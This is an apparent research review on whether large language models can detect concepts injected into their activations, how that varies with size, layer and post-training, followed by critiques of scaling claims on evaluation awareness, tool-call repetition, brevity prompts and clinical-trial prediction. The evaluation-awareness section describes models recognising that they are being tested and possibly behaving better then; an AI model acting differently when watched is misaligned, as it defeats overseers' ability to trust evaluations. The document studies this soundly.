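For each token, a language model keeps a long list of numbers, and each layer adds its own contribution to that list. Concept injection adds something from outside, a direction that stands for a concept. To find the direction for a word such as "bread", Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, recorded the activations of Anthropic's Claude models on a request to talk about bread, then subtracted the average activations for the same request about other words. If h is the list of activations at the chosen layer, v the direction and α the injection strength, the injection replaces h with

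h′ = h + αv

With a large enough α, the model starts talking about bread whatever the question. Lindsey tested whether it could also tell that someone had interfered. He told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its network, then asked whether it detected one and what it was about. The injection started just before the question and continued throughout the answer.

A model may output "bread" without having detected that the concept was injected. Lindsey therefore counted a trial as a success only if the answer affirmed an injected thought, named the right concept, reported the thought before mentioning the concept, and was coherent. Requiring the report to come first excludes answers in which the model could have worked out the concept by reading its own words.

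Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 met all four criteria in about 20% of trials when the injection was at the best strength and about two thirds of the way through the network. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the Claude models then publicly available claimed to detect one. Injecting the same concepts didn't make Opus 4.1 answer "yes" to unrelated questions whose correct answer was "no", so a general tendency to agree can't explain the result. The 20% is probably a little too high because it comes from the best of many settings. A reworded prompt gave 18% in 50 trials, which is compatible with a true rate between 9% and 31%.

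Opus 4 and 4.1 were the most capable models in the study, which suggests that the ability grows with size. But Anthropic doesn't publish parameter counts, and among the other Claude models the success rate wasn't closely related to capability. Post-training, the training that follows pretraining, also mattered, since models without it claimed to detect thoughts about as often without an injection as with one. Lindsey's results could therefore reflect a general ability of large post-trained models, or something specific to Anthropic's training or its largest models.

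### No successes in 400 trials

To tell these apart, an independent researcher repeated the experiment on Meta's instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-405B. The test used two concepts ("love" and all-caps text), five injection strengths and two prompts, with 20 trials for each of the 20 combinations. Another 80 control trials had no injection. A Claude model judged the answers by Lindsey's four criteria. None of the 400 injection trials met all four, and none of the 80 controls produced a false alarm.

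At low strengths, Llama wrote coherent text that didn't mention the concept. At high strengths it named the concept, but in the middle of nonsense. Opus has a range in between where it names the concept and still writes coherently. The researcher tried finer steps of strength and three more layers in Llama but didn't find such a range.

How much this excludes depends on where the model could have succeeded. If it succeeds with probability p in each of n independent trials, the chance of seeing no success is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest rate that is still compatible with the result:

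p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Where the model could succeed | Relevant trials | Highest compatible rate |
|---|---|---|
| In all 20 combinations, at the same rate | 400 | 0.75% |
| At one strength | 80 | 3.7% |
| At one strength with one concept | 40 | 7.2% |
| At one strength with one concept and one prompt | 20 | 14% |

The first row is the wrong one to use because Lindsey found that success depends heavily on the strength and the concept. But even the last row excludes a rate of 20%, since a model with that rate would fail 20 times in a row only about 1% of the time. The researcher therefore ran enough trials to find an effect of the size seen in Opus if it was present in any one of the combinations.

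The number of concepts is a bigger weakness than the number of trials. An average of 20% could mean that the model notices every concept a fifth of the time, or that it always notices a fifth of the concepts and never notices the rest. In the second case, two randomly chosen concepts would both fail 64% of the time (0.8²), no matter how often the researcher repeated them. The researcher would need 14 concepts to bring the chance that all of them fail below 5%.

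The truth seems to lie between these extremes. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports how often Gemma3-27B, an open-weight Google model with 27 billion parameters, detected each of 500 concepts. The average was 66% for 242 of the concepts and 9% for the other 258. Sorting the concepts by their measured rates exaggerates the gap, but the gap is still too wide for two concepts to represent all 500. The researcher chose love and capital letters because those concepts had worked on Opus, and neither is among the 50 random words used in Lindsey's main comparison.

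The researcher names two further possible causes. The model ran with 8-bit weights to fit on rented hardware, which changes the activations slightly, and the injection software differed from Anthropic's. Neither can have blocked the injection altogether, since Llama did name the concept at high strengths. But they could have narrowed or closed the range in which it both detected the concept and stayed coherent. The experiment didn't include a case known to work, which would have shown whether this happened.

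The researcher concluded from the null result, with low confidence, that the ability comes from Anthropic's post-training at the size of its largest models and is not general to large post-trained models. That conclusion goes further than the data allow, mainly because of which layers the experiment covered.

### The same model at a different layer

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, tested the same Llama model with 821 concepts, including Lindsey's 50 words. They injected each concept at eight layers, from layer 20 to layer 90 of the model's 126, and report results for four strengths, for a total of 26,272 injection trials. Depending on the layer, the model claimed to detect an injection in 4.3% to 31.7% of its coherent answers and named the right concept in 0.7% to 12.9%. It gave no false alarms in 50 trials without an injection.

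Both of the highest rates came from layer 30. The lowest rates came from late layers, with 4.3% for detection at layer 70 and 0.7% for naming the concept at layer 80. The 400 trials without a success all used layer 84, and the follow-up tests used layers 70, 90 and 100. The researcher had picked layer 84 because injection had worked best in Opus about two thirds of the way through the network, but in Llama that depth is close to the worst place.

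So the two studies hardly contradict each other. If the true success rate were 0.7%, 400 trials would produce no successes about 6% of the time, and more often if many answers were incoherent. The null result applies to late layers of Llama-3.1-405B. Nobody appears to have published a test of Lindsey's four criteria at layer 30, where the model would have had the best chance of meeting them.

The 12.9% also shouldn't stand beside the 20% for Opus as if they measured the same thing. Lederman and Mahowald leave incoherent answers out of the total, while Lindsey counts them as failures. If s is the share of coherent answers, the rate among all trials is

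rate among all trials = s × rate among coherent answers

At layer 30, this would give 6.5% if half the answers were coherent, but only 0.6% if 5% were. Lederman and Mahowald accepted strengths at which the coherent share was as low as 5% at some layers. They also kept only strengths at which the detection rate exceeded 25% at some layer, so a high maximum was partly guaranteed. The grading model was instructed to be extremely lenient about naming the concept, and the model under test didn't have to report the thought before naming it.

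Some of the detections may come from a tendency to say "yes" to this kind of question. When Lederman and Mahowald asked the model whether someone had injected a thought into another model, at many layers it said "yes" as often as when they asked about itself. They ran most of their other controls on Qwen3-235B, a mixture-of-experts model with 235 billion parameters in total and 22 billion active. With an injection at layer 30, it claimed to feel that it had hands in 29% of coherent answers, and it agreed in 16% that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported injections into itself more often than either, so a tendency to say "yes" doesn't explain the whole effect at that layer, though it might at many others.

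Even when a model detected an injection, it often failed to identify the concept. Three quarters of Qwen's wrong guesses were "apple", which was also Llama's most common wrong guess. Lederman and Mahowald then stopped the injection at the end of the prompt instead of continuing it through Qwen's answer. The detection rate barely changed, but Qwen mentioned the right concept much less often when the injection was at a middle or late layer. They conclude that the model detects that something is unusual but not what it is, and names the concept later because the injection pushes it towards the word. If so, Lindsey's criteria combine two separate abilities, and a model can fail them while reliably detecting that something has changed.

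### A signal that the answers hide

A model can also carry information about an injection and still answer "no". Lederman and Mahowald looked for this with the logit lens, which translates the activations at a middle layer into the word the model would produce if it stopped there. They examined trials in which the two models coherently denied an injection. In the middle layers, the probability of "yes" relative to "no" was often 10 to 1,000 times as high as without an injection, but it dropped again before the output. The effect was specific to the question about injected thoughts, since an injection lowered the ratio on ordinary questions with the answer "no".

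Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, found the same pattern in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a model with 32 billion parameters. They injected one of nine concepts while the model processed the first part of a conversation, then removed it before asking the question, so the model could detect it only from traces left in its memory of the earlier text. They measured the probability of "yes" directly instead of sampling answers, which makes very small changes visible.

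With a plain prompt, the injection raised the probability of "yes" from 0.2% to 0.3%. After the researchers added a document explaining how a model might access its earlier states, the injection raised it from 0.8% to 39.9%. Someone who had sampled a few hundred answers to the plain prompt would have reported a null result and naturally but mistakenly concluded that the model was too small.

However, the same document had the opposite effect on Llama-3.3-70B. Its accuracy at separating injections from controls was 75% without the document and 38% with it, where chance is 50%. For the 32-billion-parameter model, a vague question about whether some concept seemed especially salient worked better than the accurate description, and it worked best with meaningless filler text in front. Changing the prompt can alter this effect by more than most differences between models, so comparing two models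 with a single prompt gives only weak evidence about the effect of size.

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also tested how the injection affected answers to other questions. It hardly changed answers to questions with obvious answers, but it shifted answers about common misconceptions, such as whether snakes have eyelids, by up to 26 points towards "yes". Under some prompts, this shift was larger than the one for the question about injected thoughts. The injection may therefore make the model's answers less certain in general. This can't be the whole explanation, since the activations also revealed which of the nine concepts was injected, though accuracy varied by concept. At best, the model almost always chose "programming" correctly from a numbered list, but it never chose "cats" or "bread".

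### Post-training at a fixed size

Macar and colleagues provide the best evidence about where the ability comes from, because they varied the training while keeping the model's size the same. OLMo-3.1-32B allows this comparison because its developers published checkpoints after each stage of training. After supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates good answers, it claimed to detect an injection 11.5 points less often when there was one than when there wasn't. After the next stage, direct preference optimisation (DPO), in which the model learns from pairs of answers to prefer the better one, it claimed detection 9.8 points more often with an injection than without.

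The researchers then trained the fine-tuned version further themselves. Ordinary DPO produced a difference of 14.4 points between injections and controls, DPO with randomly shuffled preferences 0.6, and DPO with the preferences reversed −21.8. Training the model to imitate the preferred answers gave −13.5. The ability to tell injections from controls therefore seems to come from learning to contrast good and bad answers. Training on each kind of preference data alone worked to some extent, so the data didn't have to be about any particular subject.

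Macar and colleagues also traced how Gemma3-27B arrives at its answer. Some of its features, which they call gates, promote "no" by default. An injection activates other features in earlier layers, which suppress the gates. Post-training teaches models to refuse certain requests and to deny having thoughts, so the researchers removed the direction in Gemma's activations that is associated with refusal. As the table shows, its detection rate rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and its false alarms increased too.

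| Source | Model | Reports an injection | Also names the concept | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey | Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | | about 20%, all four criteria | 0% |
| Independent attempt | Llama-3.1-405B, late layers | | 0%, all four criteria | 0% |
| Lederman and Mahowald | Llama-3.1-405B, best layer | 31.7% | 12.9% | 0% |
| Lederman and Mahowald | Qwen3-235B, best layer for each measure | 53.9% | 13.9% | 0% |
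| Macar and colleagues | Gemma3-27B | 10.8% | 4.6% | 0% |
| Macar and colleagues | Gemma3-27B without the refusal direction | 63.8% | 24.1% | 7.3% |

The last row is the hardest to explain by model size. After Macar and colleagues removed its refusal direction, a 27-billion-parameter model noticed and named the concept about as often as Opus did. The change added no parameters and taught the model nothing about injections. The model's false alarms make the comparison less favorable to it, and the scoring wasn't identical. Lindsey co-wrote the study, so it isn't independent of the original claim. But Macar and colleagues also removed the refusal direction from other open-weight models, with 8 to 32 billion parameters, and those responded similarly.

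### False positives and nulls in small models

In models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters, asking for a yes or no can give a misleading positive result. Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026), in *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, injected concepts into Llama-3.1-8B at 40 combinations of layer and strength. They measured how far each injection pushed the model towards "yes" on a question about an injected thought and on control questions, such as whether the Moon is made of green cheese. The two shifts were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.999. Without the control questions, an experimenter would have mistaken this small-model artifact for introspection. Opus 4.1 didn't show this general bias, and Lederman and Mahowald found little of it in their large models, though they did find a bias limited to questions similar to the one about an injected thought.

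Hahami and colleagues injected the concept into one of several numbered sentences and asked the model which one it was, so a tendency to say "yes" couldn't raise its score. With five sentences, guessing would be right 20% of the time. At the best layer and injection strength, Llama-1B was right at most 20% of the time, Llama-3B about 65% and Llama-8B about 88%. This is the clearest evidence in any of these studies that the ability grows with size within a model family.

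Averaged over all layers and strengths, the same three models scored only 9.6%, 14.4% and 16.8% with ten sentences, where guessing gives 10%. A researcher who had picked one setting without a search would probably have found the 8-billion-parameter model close to chance. The best scores are also hard to interpret, because Hahami and colleagues list 100% with ten sentences for both larger models but 65% and 88% on the easier version with five.

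Fine-tuning on examples of the task raised Llama-1B's average from 9.6% to 60.6%, while Llama-8B reached only 28.3%. A model with a billion parameters can therefore learn to find the altered sentence, so its earlier failure doesn't mean it was too small to carry the information.

*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) reports a null result from a much larger test, which covered eight open-weight models with 0.5 to 15 billion parameters. None could detect whether its computation had changed. Ferrara measured detection with the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen trial with a change gets a higher detection score than one without, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 0.5. The models scored 0.5007 over 11,216 pairs of trials, and Ferrara puts any advantage over guessing below 0.15 percentage points.

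To show that the test could have found an effect, Ferrara fine-tuned one of the models, Qwen2.5-7B, to report such changes. It then answered correctly on all 100 trials with a change and all 100 without. Ferrara gives its sensitivity as d′ = 5.15, where

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

and z converts a probability to standard deviations of a normal distribution. A perfect score would make d′ infinite. The value 5.15 is what one gets by the common convention of replacing 100% and 0% with 99.5% and 0.5% when there are 100 trials of each kind, so it is the highest score this control could have received.

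The control shows that the procedure detects a model that always reports the change, but it isn't evidence that the procedure would detect a model that notices only a tenth of the changes. The 11,216 pairs all come from two models with about 7 billion parameters, so the tight bound doesn't cover the other six models, which had far fewer trials. The separate estimates for two of the eight models were clearly positive before they were averaged with negative ones.

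Even for the two 7-billion-parameter models, the bound depends on how Ferrara treated answers that the software couldn't read. Leaving them out gives d′ = 0.004, while counting them as a failure to report gives −0.122. Qwen2.5-7B always gave the same yes-or-no answer, but its stated confidence was lower on trials with a change, and distinguished them from trials without one with an AUROC of 0.647. An almost constant answer gives a very precise estimate of zero, much as the small models that kept choosing one letter had very stable MMLU scores.

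Ferrara's null result is compatible with the positive results on larger models, but it doesn't show that size explains the difference. He set activations to zero, scaled them, added noise to them or replaced them, but never injected a concept. In Lindsey's experiments, the type of injection mattered. Opus 4.1 detected random directions in only 9 of 100 trials, and only when they were injected at about four times the strength at which it detected concepts best. Ferrara leaves the question open for larger models.

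### Noticing something unusual

A model that reliably reports injections might be observing its own activations, or it might only be detecting that something about the situation is odd. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, tried to separate these possibilities with a third kind of trial, in which they left the activations unchanged and added text to the prompt telling the model that it was obsessed with a certain concept. A model that observes its activations should be able to distinguish this from an injection.

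Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B reproduced Lindsey's basic result, detecting a fair number of injections with few false alarms. But when they could report only an injection or nothing, they also labelled many of the obsession prompts as injections. When given a separate option for manipulation through the prompt, Llama still mostly chose "injection", and Qwen mostly chose "no intervention". Singh and colleagues conclude that the models may be sensitive only to irregularities in general.

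This conclusion limits what the positive results mean, but it doesn't make them null results. The models distinguished injections from ordinary trials even though the text was the same in both, so they must have used something in their activations. Singh and colleagues also acknowledge that failing to identify the source of a disturbance is weak evidence that a model can't detect one. Their argument would apply equally to a larger model that scored 100% in Lindsey's experiment.

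Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, raise a similar doubt about finding the altered sentence. They trained a linear classifier to read the sentence's position from the activations of OLMo 3 32B. After the model had seen only 8.4 billion training tokens, the classifier was right 98% of the time, while the model itself was still at chance (one in nine, or 11%). The classifier even beat chance on untrained networks with random weights. A strong injection evidently leaves a trace that is easy to find, so a model could learn to use it without any wider access to its own computation.

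During training, the OLMo model went from guessing to choosing the right sentence 89.6% of the time. Its size didn't change, so the improvement came from training alone. It was a base model, meaning it had no post-training, so its success seems to conflict with Macar and colleagues' results, but choosing a sentence is a different task from saying whether anything happened at all. The second task also requires the model to say "no" when nothing has happened, which base models fail to do.

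The 89.6% came from an injection at layer 0. At layer 6, with the same relative strength, the model was right only 37.7% of the time. Moving the injection by six of the model's 64 layers made a larger difference than the gap between Llama-3B and Llama-8B in Hahami and colleagues' experiment.

### What the evidence excludes

Open-weight models with 27 and 32 billion parameters can report an injection, which rules out the claim that only models larger than 405 billion can. Size also isn't enough. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2.5-72B are almost the same size, but in Singh and colleagues' experiment Llama reported many injections and Qwen almost none. With a different prompt, Pearson-Vogel and colleagues got between 79% and 94% accuracy from the same Qwen model. Size may still raise the success rate, as it did within the Llama family, and these results don't rule out that Opus's 20% success rate is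 partly due to its larger size.

Post-training clearly matters for answering yes or no without false alarms. Gemma, OLMo and Claude all failed at this after pretraining alone. Other companies' post-training can also work, since Meta's, Google's and Alibaba's models pass the basic test. It is still unclear whether Anthropic's training accounts for the higher rate under all four criteria. Finding out would require comparing two models of equal size with different post-training, one of them Anthropic's, and outsiders don't have access to the weights of Opus.

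The strict success criterion explains part of the difference between studies. At layer 30 of Llama-3.1-405B, requiring the model to identify the right concept reduces the success rate from 31.7% to 12.9%, and counting incoherent answers as failures would reduce it further. The criterion alone can't explain the rate of zero, since the reduced rate may well still be several per cent. The choice of layer is a simpler explanation for the rest than a missing ability, although 8-bit weights and the two concepts chosen could also have contributed.

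A null result at 405 billion parameters therefore had much the same problem as one from a small model, since it came from a setting where the effect was hard to see. The next test would apply all four criteria at layer 30, with several dozen concepts and without 8-bit weights. If the model still never succeeded, the case for something special about Opus would be much stronger. If it succeeded in a few per cent of trials, the next question would be why Opus does better, and answering that would require knowing how large Opus is.

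## Do other behavioural effects grow, shrink or reverse with size?

Researchers have claimed that some behavioural effects grow with model size, others fade, and a few appear mainly in large models. As with introspection, the models they compare usually differ in more than size, so the trend a study finds can depend on its choice of models, problems or significance test.

### Evaluation awareness

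Evaluation awareness is a model's internal or stated recognition that someone is testing it. A model that recognises a test could behave better during it than in ordinary use, so safety researchers want to know whether larger models recognise tests more easily. Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* that evaluation awareness grows as a power law, in proportion to model size raised to a fixed exponent. They report results for 15 open-weight models from four families, with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters.

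They used a linear probe, which looks for a direction in a model's activations that separates two kinds of text. At each layer, the direction v is the average activation on examples about testing minus the average on examples about deployment (ordinary use), taken from a set of 203 examples. For a new prompt of T tokens with activations h₁ to h_T, the probe computes

score = (v·h₁ + … + v·h_T)/T

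Chaudhary and colleagues applied it to 400 prompts from the Situational Awareness Dataset, some from evaluations and some from deployment. They recorded the absolute difference between the AUROC at the best layer and 0.5, the value for guessing. That difference can't exceed 0.5, so it can't follow a power law indefinitely.

They also excluded the Qwen 2.5 family, citing unusual probe results and earlier reports that its models had seen test questions during training. According to their appendix, awareness did not increase with size in that family, which contradicts the law. Outside Qwen, they name only ten models: five from Gemma 3, two each from Phi-3 and Llama 3.1, and one from GPT-OSS.

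*Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (Manek, 2026) used nearly the same probe on 11 models, including six sizes of Qwen 2.5. Manek also asked each model whether each of the 400 prompts was more likely to come from an evaluation or from deployment. Half the prompts came from each source, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Family | Parameters | Probe AUROC, best layer | Accuracy when asked |
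|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.5 billion | 0.711 | 56.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 1.5 billion | 0.791 | 49.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 3 billion | 0.792 | 47.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 7 billion | 0.690 | 59.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 14 billion | 0.754 | 61.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 32 billion | 0.730 | 58.8% |
| Gemma 2 | 2 billion | 0.756 | 77.0% |
| Gemma 2 | 9 billion | 0.660 | 61.0% |
| Gemma 2 | 27 billion | 0.586 | 50.7% |
| Llama 3.2 | 1 billion | 0.873 | 50.8% |
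| Llama 3.2 | 3 billion | 0.694 | 51.5% |

With 200 prompts of each kind, an AUROC near 0.75 has a standard error of about 0.024. If the estimates are independent, Qwen's drop between 3 and 7 billion parameters is about three standard errors, and its recovery at 14 billion is less than two. Gemma 2's decline is about four and a half standard errors.

Picking the best layer on the same prompts used to score it inflates all of these scores. If all 46 layers of Gemma 2 27B were useless and independent, the best would typically reach about 0.56 by luck. Layers aren't independent, so the real increase is smaller, but 0.586 may still be little better than guessing.

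Manek found no sign that Qwen had memorised the test. No model in any family closely reproduced the rest of a question when given the first 60%, and every model predicted the text of the test questions less well than that of similar questions from the same dataset.

More basically, the probe may not measure whether the model recognises a test. In Qwen 14B the best layer was the first of 48, and by Manek's description the probe reads the activations that enter a layer. Before the first layer, each token still has the same vector it would have in any text. Manek built the probe direction from the activations at the token that gives the answer, such as A or B, so at that point the direction can contain only the difference between the vectors for the answer tokens. If so, an AUROC of 0.754 shows that the two sets of prompts use different words, but is not evidence that the model recognises a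 test. In Qwen 32B the best layer was the second.

The direct question avoids this problem, but Manek tried only one wording of it, and Llama 3.2 1B gave a readable answer to just 60% of the prompts. Each accuracy has a standard error of about 2.5 points, much smaller than Gemma 2's fall from 77.0% to 50.7%.

### How pooling families changes a trend

When researchers fit a single line through models from several families, its slope combines two different comparisons:

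pooled slope = w × (slope within families) + (1 − w) × (slope between family averages)

Here w is the share of the variation in log size that lies within families. The second term compares one developer's models with another's. Families differ in data, design and post-training, so this term can be positive or negative regardless of the effect of size.

Pooling model families can hide opposite trends, as it does with Manek's accuracies. For each tenfold increase in size, accuracy rises by 4.8 points in Qwen 2.5 and falls by 23 points in Gemma 2. A single line through all nine models has a slope of −0.3 points, which looks like no effect of size.

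Pooling model families can also create a trend. Suppose a study had included only Qwen at 1.5 and 3 billion parameters and Gemma at 9 and 27 billion. The larger model is less accurate in both families, yet a line fitted to all four models rises by 4.2 points per tenfold increase in size, because the Gemma models are larger and more accurate than the Qwen models.

Fitting a separate level for each family removes the second term, but this only helps if each family has enough sizes. Among the 15 possible pairs of Manek's six Qwen models, the larger model has the higher AUROC in seven and the lower AUROC in eight. Chaudhary and colleagues had at most two sizes in three of their four families. They also found a substantially higher AUROC for GPT-OSS-20B with its default chat format than with either of two alternatives. Each family has its own default format, so fitting one line to all the families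 can make an effect of format look like an effect of size.

Qwen 2.5 is the only family in both studies, and both found that its awareness didn't grow steadily with size. Manek didn't test Gemma 3, Phi-3 or Llama 3.1, so awareness may still grow with size in some of those. Neither study tested models above 70 billion parameters. Probes also can't show whether a model acts on what it recognises.

### Failed calls and failed programs

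Some effects seem to weaken as models grow. *Feedback That Backfires*, the study of small agents that repeat a tool call they have just seen fail, measures the effect as

G = log P(call before the failure) − log P(same call after the failure)

A negative G means that recording the failure made the model more likely to repeat the call. The study tested why by replacing the error message with a neutral acknowledgement. Any remaining increase must come from having the call in the transcript, where the model can copy it.

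| Model | Parameters | G | Increase from copying | Exact repeats after the failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 | 135 million | −23.9 | 21.7 | 43% |
| SmolLM2 | 360 million | −18.6 | 16.1 | 41% |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.5 billion | −13.9 | 9.9 | 3% |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion | −21.5 | 18.3 | 0% |
| Llama 3.2 | 1.2 billion | −12.4 | 9.4 | 0% |
| SmolLM2 | 1.7 billion | −13.9 | 11.7 | 27% |

SmolLM2 is the only family with more than one size, so the evidence that the effect weakens with size within a family comes from three models. In those three, the effect weakens entirely because the larger models copy less. The error message itself adds 2.2 to 2.5 at every size, so the larger models don't make better use of it.

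The last column shows that the Qwen3 model never repeated the failed call exactly, although its G is the second most negative in the table. The call was so unlikely beforehand that even a large increase in its probability rarely made it the most likely choice. Someone who counted repeats would have reported no effect at 0.6 billion parameters and a strong one at 1.7 billion.

A line through all six models reaches zero at 37.6 billion parameters. Leaving out one model at a time moves that point to anywhere between 20 and 79 billion, and the study advises against trusting it. The slope depends less on which models are included. It is 9.5 per tenfold increase in size for all six models and 8.9 for the SmolLM2 models alone.

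Verma (2026), in *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, studied a related tendency in models with 1.3 to 7 billion parameters. The models wrote short programs for 378 tasks and got up to eight more attempts when a program failed its tests. In one condition, every retry used the original prompt. In another, the prompt also contained the failed program and a notice that it was wrong. Showing the failed program lowered the final share of solved tasks by 6.1 percentage points for Qwen2.5-Coder at 1.5 billion parameters and by 6.9 at 3 billion. At 7 billion, the loss was 1.9 points, too small to distinguish from noise. Adding the test output to the notice made no measurable difference at any size.

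Copying didn't decline with model size over this range. With the failed program in the prompt, 33 to 68% of retries were almost identical to the previous attempt, compared with 2 to 14% without it, and the increase in similarity was about the same at each size. Verma's explanation is that copying does less harm when the model is better, because its failed program is a better starting point. The loss was strongly correlated with the share of tasks a model solved at the first attempt (r = 0.96), and Verma concludes that it depends on capability, not size or family.

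Some of that correlation is arithmetic, because only failed tasks get a retry. A model that fails 80% of tasks at first can therefore lose far more than one that fails 29%. The last column of the table shows each loss divided by the share of tasks the model retried.

| Model | Solved at first attempt | Loss, all tasks (points) | Loss, retried tasks (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B | 20.1% | 13.8 | 17.3 |
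| Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, 16-bit weights | 56.1% | 7.9 | 18.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, 4-bit weights | 56.6% | 6.1 | 14.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 3B | 59.8% | 6.9 | 17.2 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 60.8% | 4.5 | 11.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 70.9% | 1.9 | 6.5 |

DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B stood out when the loss was measured over all tasks, but on retried tasks alone its loss is similar to that of Qwen at 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. On those tasks, the correlation between loss and first-attempt success drops to 0.59, while the correlation between loss and log size is 0.81. Six configurations, two of them the same model at different precisions, are too few to show whether size or capability matters more. Verma is probably right that model family matters little, but the data don't rule out an effect of size.

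### Problems that large models failed

Hakim (2026), in *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, describes an effect that appears mainly in large models. Hakim ran 31 models, with 0.5 to 405 billion parameters, on 1,485 problems from five standard tests. On 115 of the problems, models with at most 10 billion parameters did better on average than models with at least 70 billion. Hakim then asked three small and four larger models, including Llama-3.1-405B, for short answers to those 115 problems.

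The larger models' accuracy rose from 40.2% to 66.5%, while the small models' accuracy fell from 84.4% to 81.3%. Llama-3.1-405B went from 41.5% to 67.2%. Hakim concludes that large models write too much and introduce errors as they elaborate, and that standard prompts therefore hide what they can do.

Choosing the problems this way can produce the same pattern even if brevity has no effect. Suppose a model always solves 70% of problems, never solves 10%, and has a 50% chance on each of the other 20%, depending on the exact wording of the prompt. It scores 80% whatever the prompt. Half of the problems it gets wrong under the first prompt are ones it never solves, and it has a 50% chance on the rest, so under any other prompt it will get 25% of them right. On the problems it got right, its accuracy will drop from 100% to about 94%.

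This is regression to the mean. Hakim selected problems on which large models had done badly and small models well, so even an irrelevant change of wording should raise the large models' scores and slightly lower the small models' scores. Repeating the original prompt wouldn't have revealed this, because the models always chose the most likely next token and would have given the same answers again. A harmless rewording of the prompt would have been a suitable control.

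The coin-toss example doesn't measure how much of the 26-point gain comes from selection. Running the brief prompt on all 1,485 problems would have shown whether it helps overall. A 26-point gain on 115 problems is about 30 more correct answers, or 2 points on the full set. If the brief prompt lowered the larger models' accuracy on the other 1,370 problems by 2.2 points, they would have no overall gain.

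The brief prompt also changed the answer format. On the three multiple-choice tests, the original prompt contained only the question and the word "Answer", while the brief prompt asked for a letter and one sentence of explanation. The software marked an answer wrong if it couldn't find a choice in it. The difference between small and larger models on these tests moved by 34 to 53 points in favour of the larger ones. On BoolQ, where the original prompt already asked for only "Yes" or "No", the small models' lead grew slightly, from 23.5 to 24.3 points. BoolQ is also the only test on which answers to the selected problems were significantly longer than answers to the rest, so if long answers caused the small models' lead, the brief prompt should have reduced it there.

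Hakim checked 200 random answers and found the software had read 98.5% of them correctly. But unreadable answers count as failures, so they would be more common on problems chosen because large models failed them than in a random sample.

Under the brief prompt, the larger models overtook the small ones on GSM8K and on a science and mathematics section of MMLU. These reversals come from 13 and 11 problems respectively, so the larger models' 7.7-point lead on GSM8K is a difference of one problem.

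Hakim calls the reduction in the gap an upper bound, because the four larger models were chosen partly for showing the problem strongly. Two of them, with 32 and 67 billion parameters, were also below the study's threshold for a large model. The results show that changing the prompt can move a 405-billion-parameter model's score on selected problems by 26 points, but not that brevity caused the change or that large models benefit more from brevity than small ones, whose scores started too high to rise much.

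### Comparing significance between sizes

A study can choose its problems fairly and still overstate the effect of size when it compares results. Koyun (2026), in *Does Your Trial Simulator Know What the Drug Does?*, tests whether language models use knowledge about a treatment to predict the result of a clinical trial. A model reads a trial's registered plan and predicts the difference in outcome between the treatment group and the control group. It does so once with the treatment described and once with that information withheld. Interventional skill is the share of the squared prediction error that the description removes:

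IS = 1 − MSE(treatment shown)/MSE(treatment withheld)

Koyun tested three models on 878 comparisons from 655 trials. In a second version, the prompt also contained labels and descriptions from the posted results, which can hint at the outcome. The table shows 95% intervals.

| Model | Registered plan only | With labels from posted results |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.20 [0.08, 0.31] | 0.27 [0.16, 0.37] |
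| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.08 [−0.01, 0.17] | 0.11 [−0.01, 0.23] |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.08 [0.00, 0.15] | 0.09 [0.02, 0.16] |

Koyun writes that language models have this skill "in proportion to scale". With the registered plan only, the interval for Sonnet excludes zero, while those for the two smaller models include it, though Llama's only barely does (its lower limit is −0.002). This difference does not establish that the large model has a skill that the smaller ones lack.

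But each interval only compares one model with zero, so it is misleading to compare models by whether their intervals exclude zero. In the second column, Haiku's estimate of 0.11 is higher than Llama's 0.09, yet only Llama's interval excludes zero, because Llama's estimate is more precise. This doesn't show that Llama has more skill than Haiku.

A claim about size requires an interval for the difference between the models. Dividing the width of each model's interval by 3.92 gives standard errors of about 0.058 for Sonnet and 0.047 for Haiku. Sonnet and Haiku differ by 0.12. If the estimates are independent, their variances add, so the difference has a standard error of 0.074 and an interval from −0.03 to 0.27, which includes zero. Sonnet and Llama differ by 0.13, with an interval from −0.01 to 0.26, which also includes zero.

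That doesn't show that the three models are equally good. By the usual rule, the minimum detectable difference between Sonnet and Haiku is 2.8 × 0.074, or 0.21, which is slightly more than Sonnet's entire skill. All three models predicted the same trials, so their errors are probably correlated, which would make the estimated differences between them more precise. A correlation of 0.33 would be enough to make Sonnet's difference from Haiku significant, and 0.16 would be enough for its difference from Llama.

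With the labels from posted results, the difference between Sonnet and Llama is 0.18, with an interval from 0.05 to 0.31, which is significant if the estimates are independent. Sonnet is probably better than Llama at this task, but this doesn't yet show an effect of size, because the two models come from different developers and different years. Sonnet's size is also not public, so we can't check whether the difference is "in proportion" to size.

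Sonnet may also have been trained on more of the answers, because its training data run to January 2026, while Haiku's end in July 2025 and Llama's in December 2023. No trial in the test set is recent enough to rule out exposure for Sonnet.

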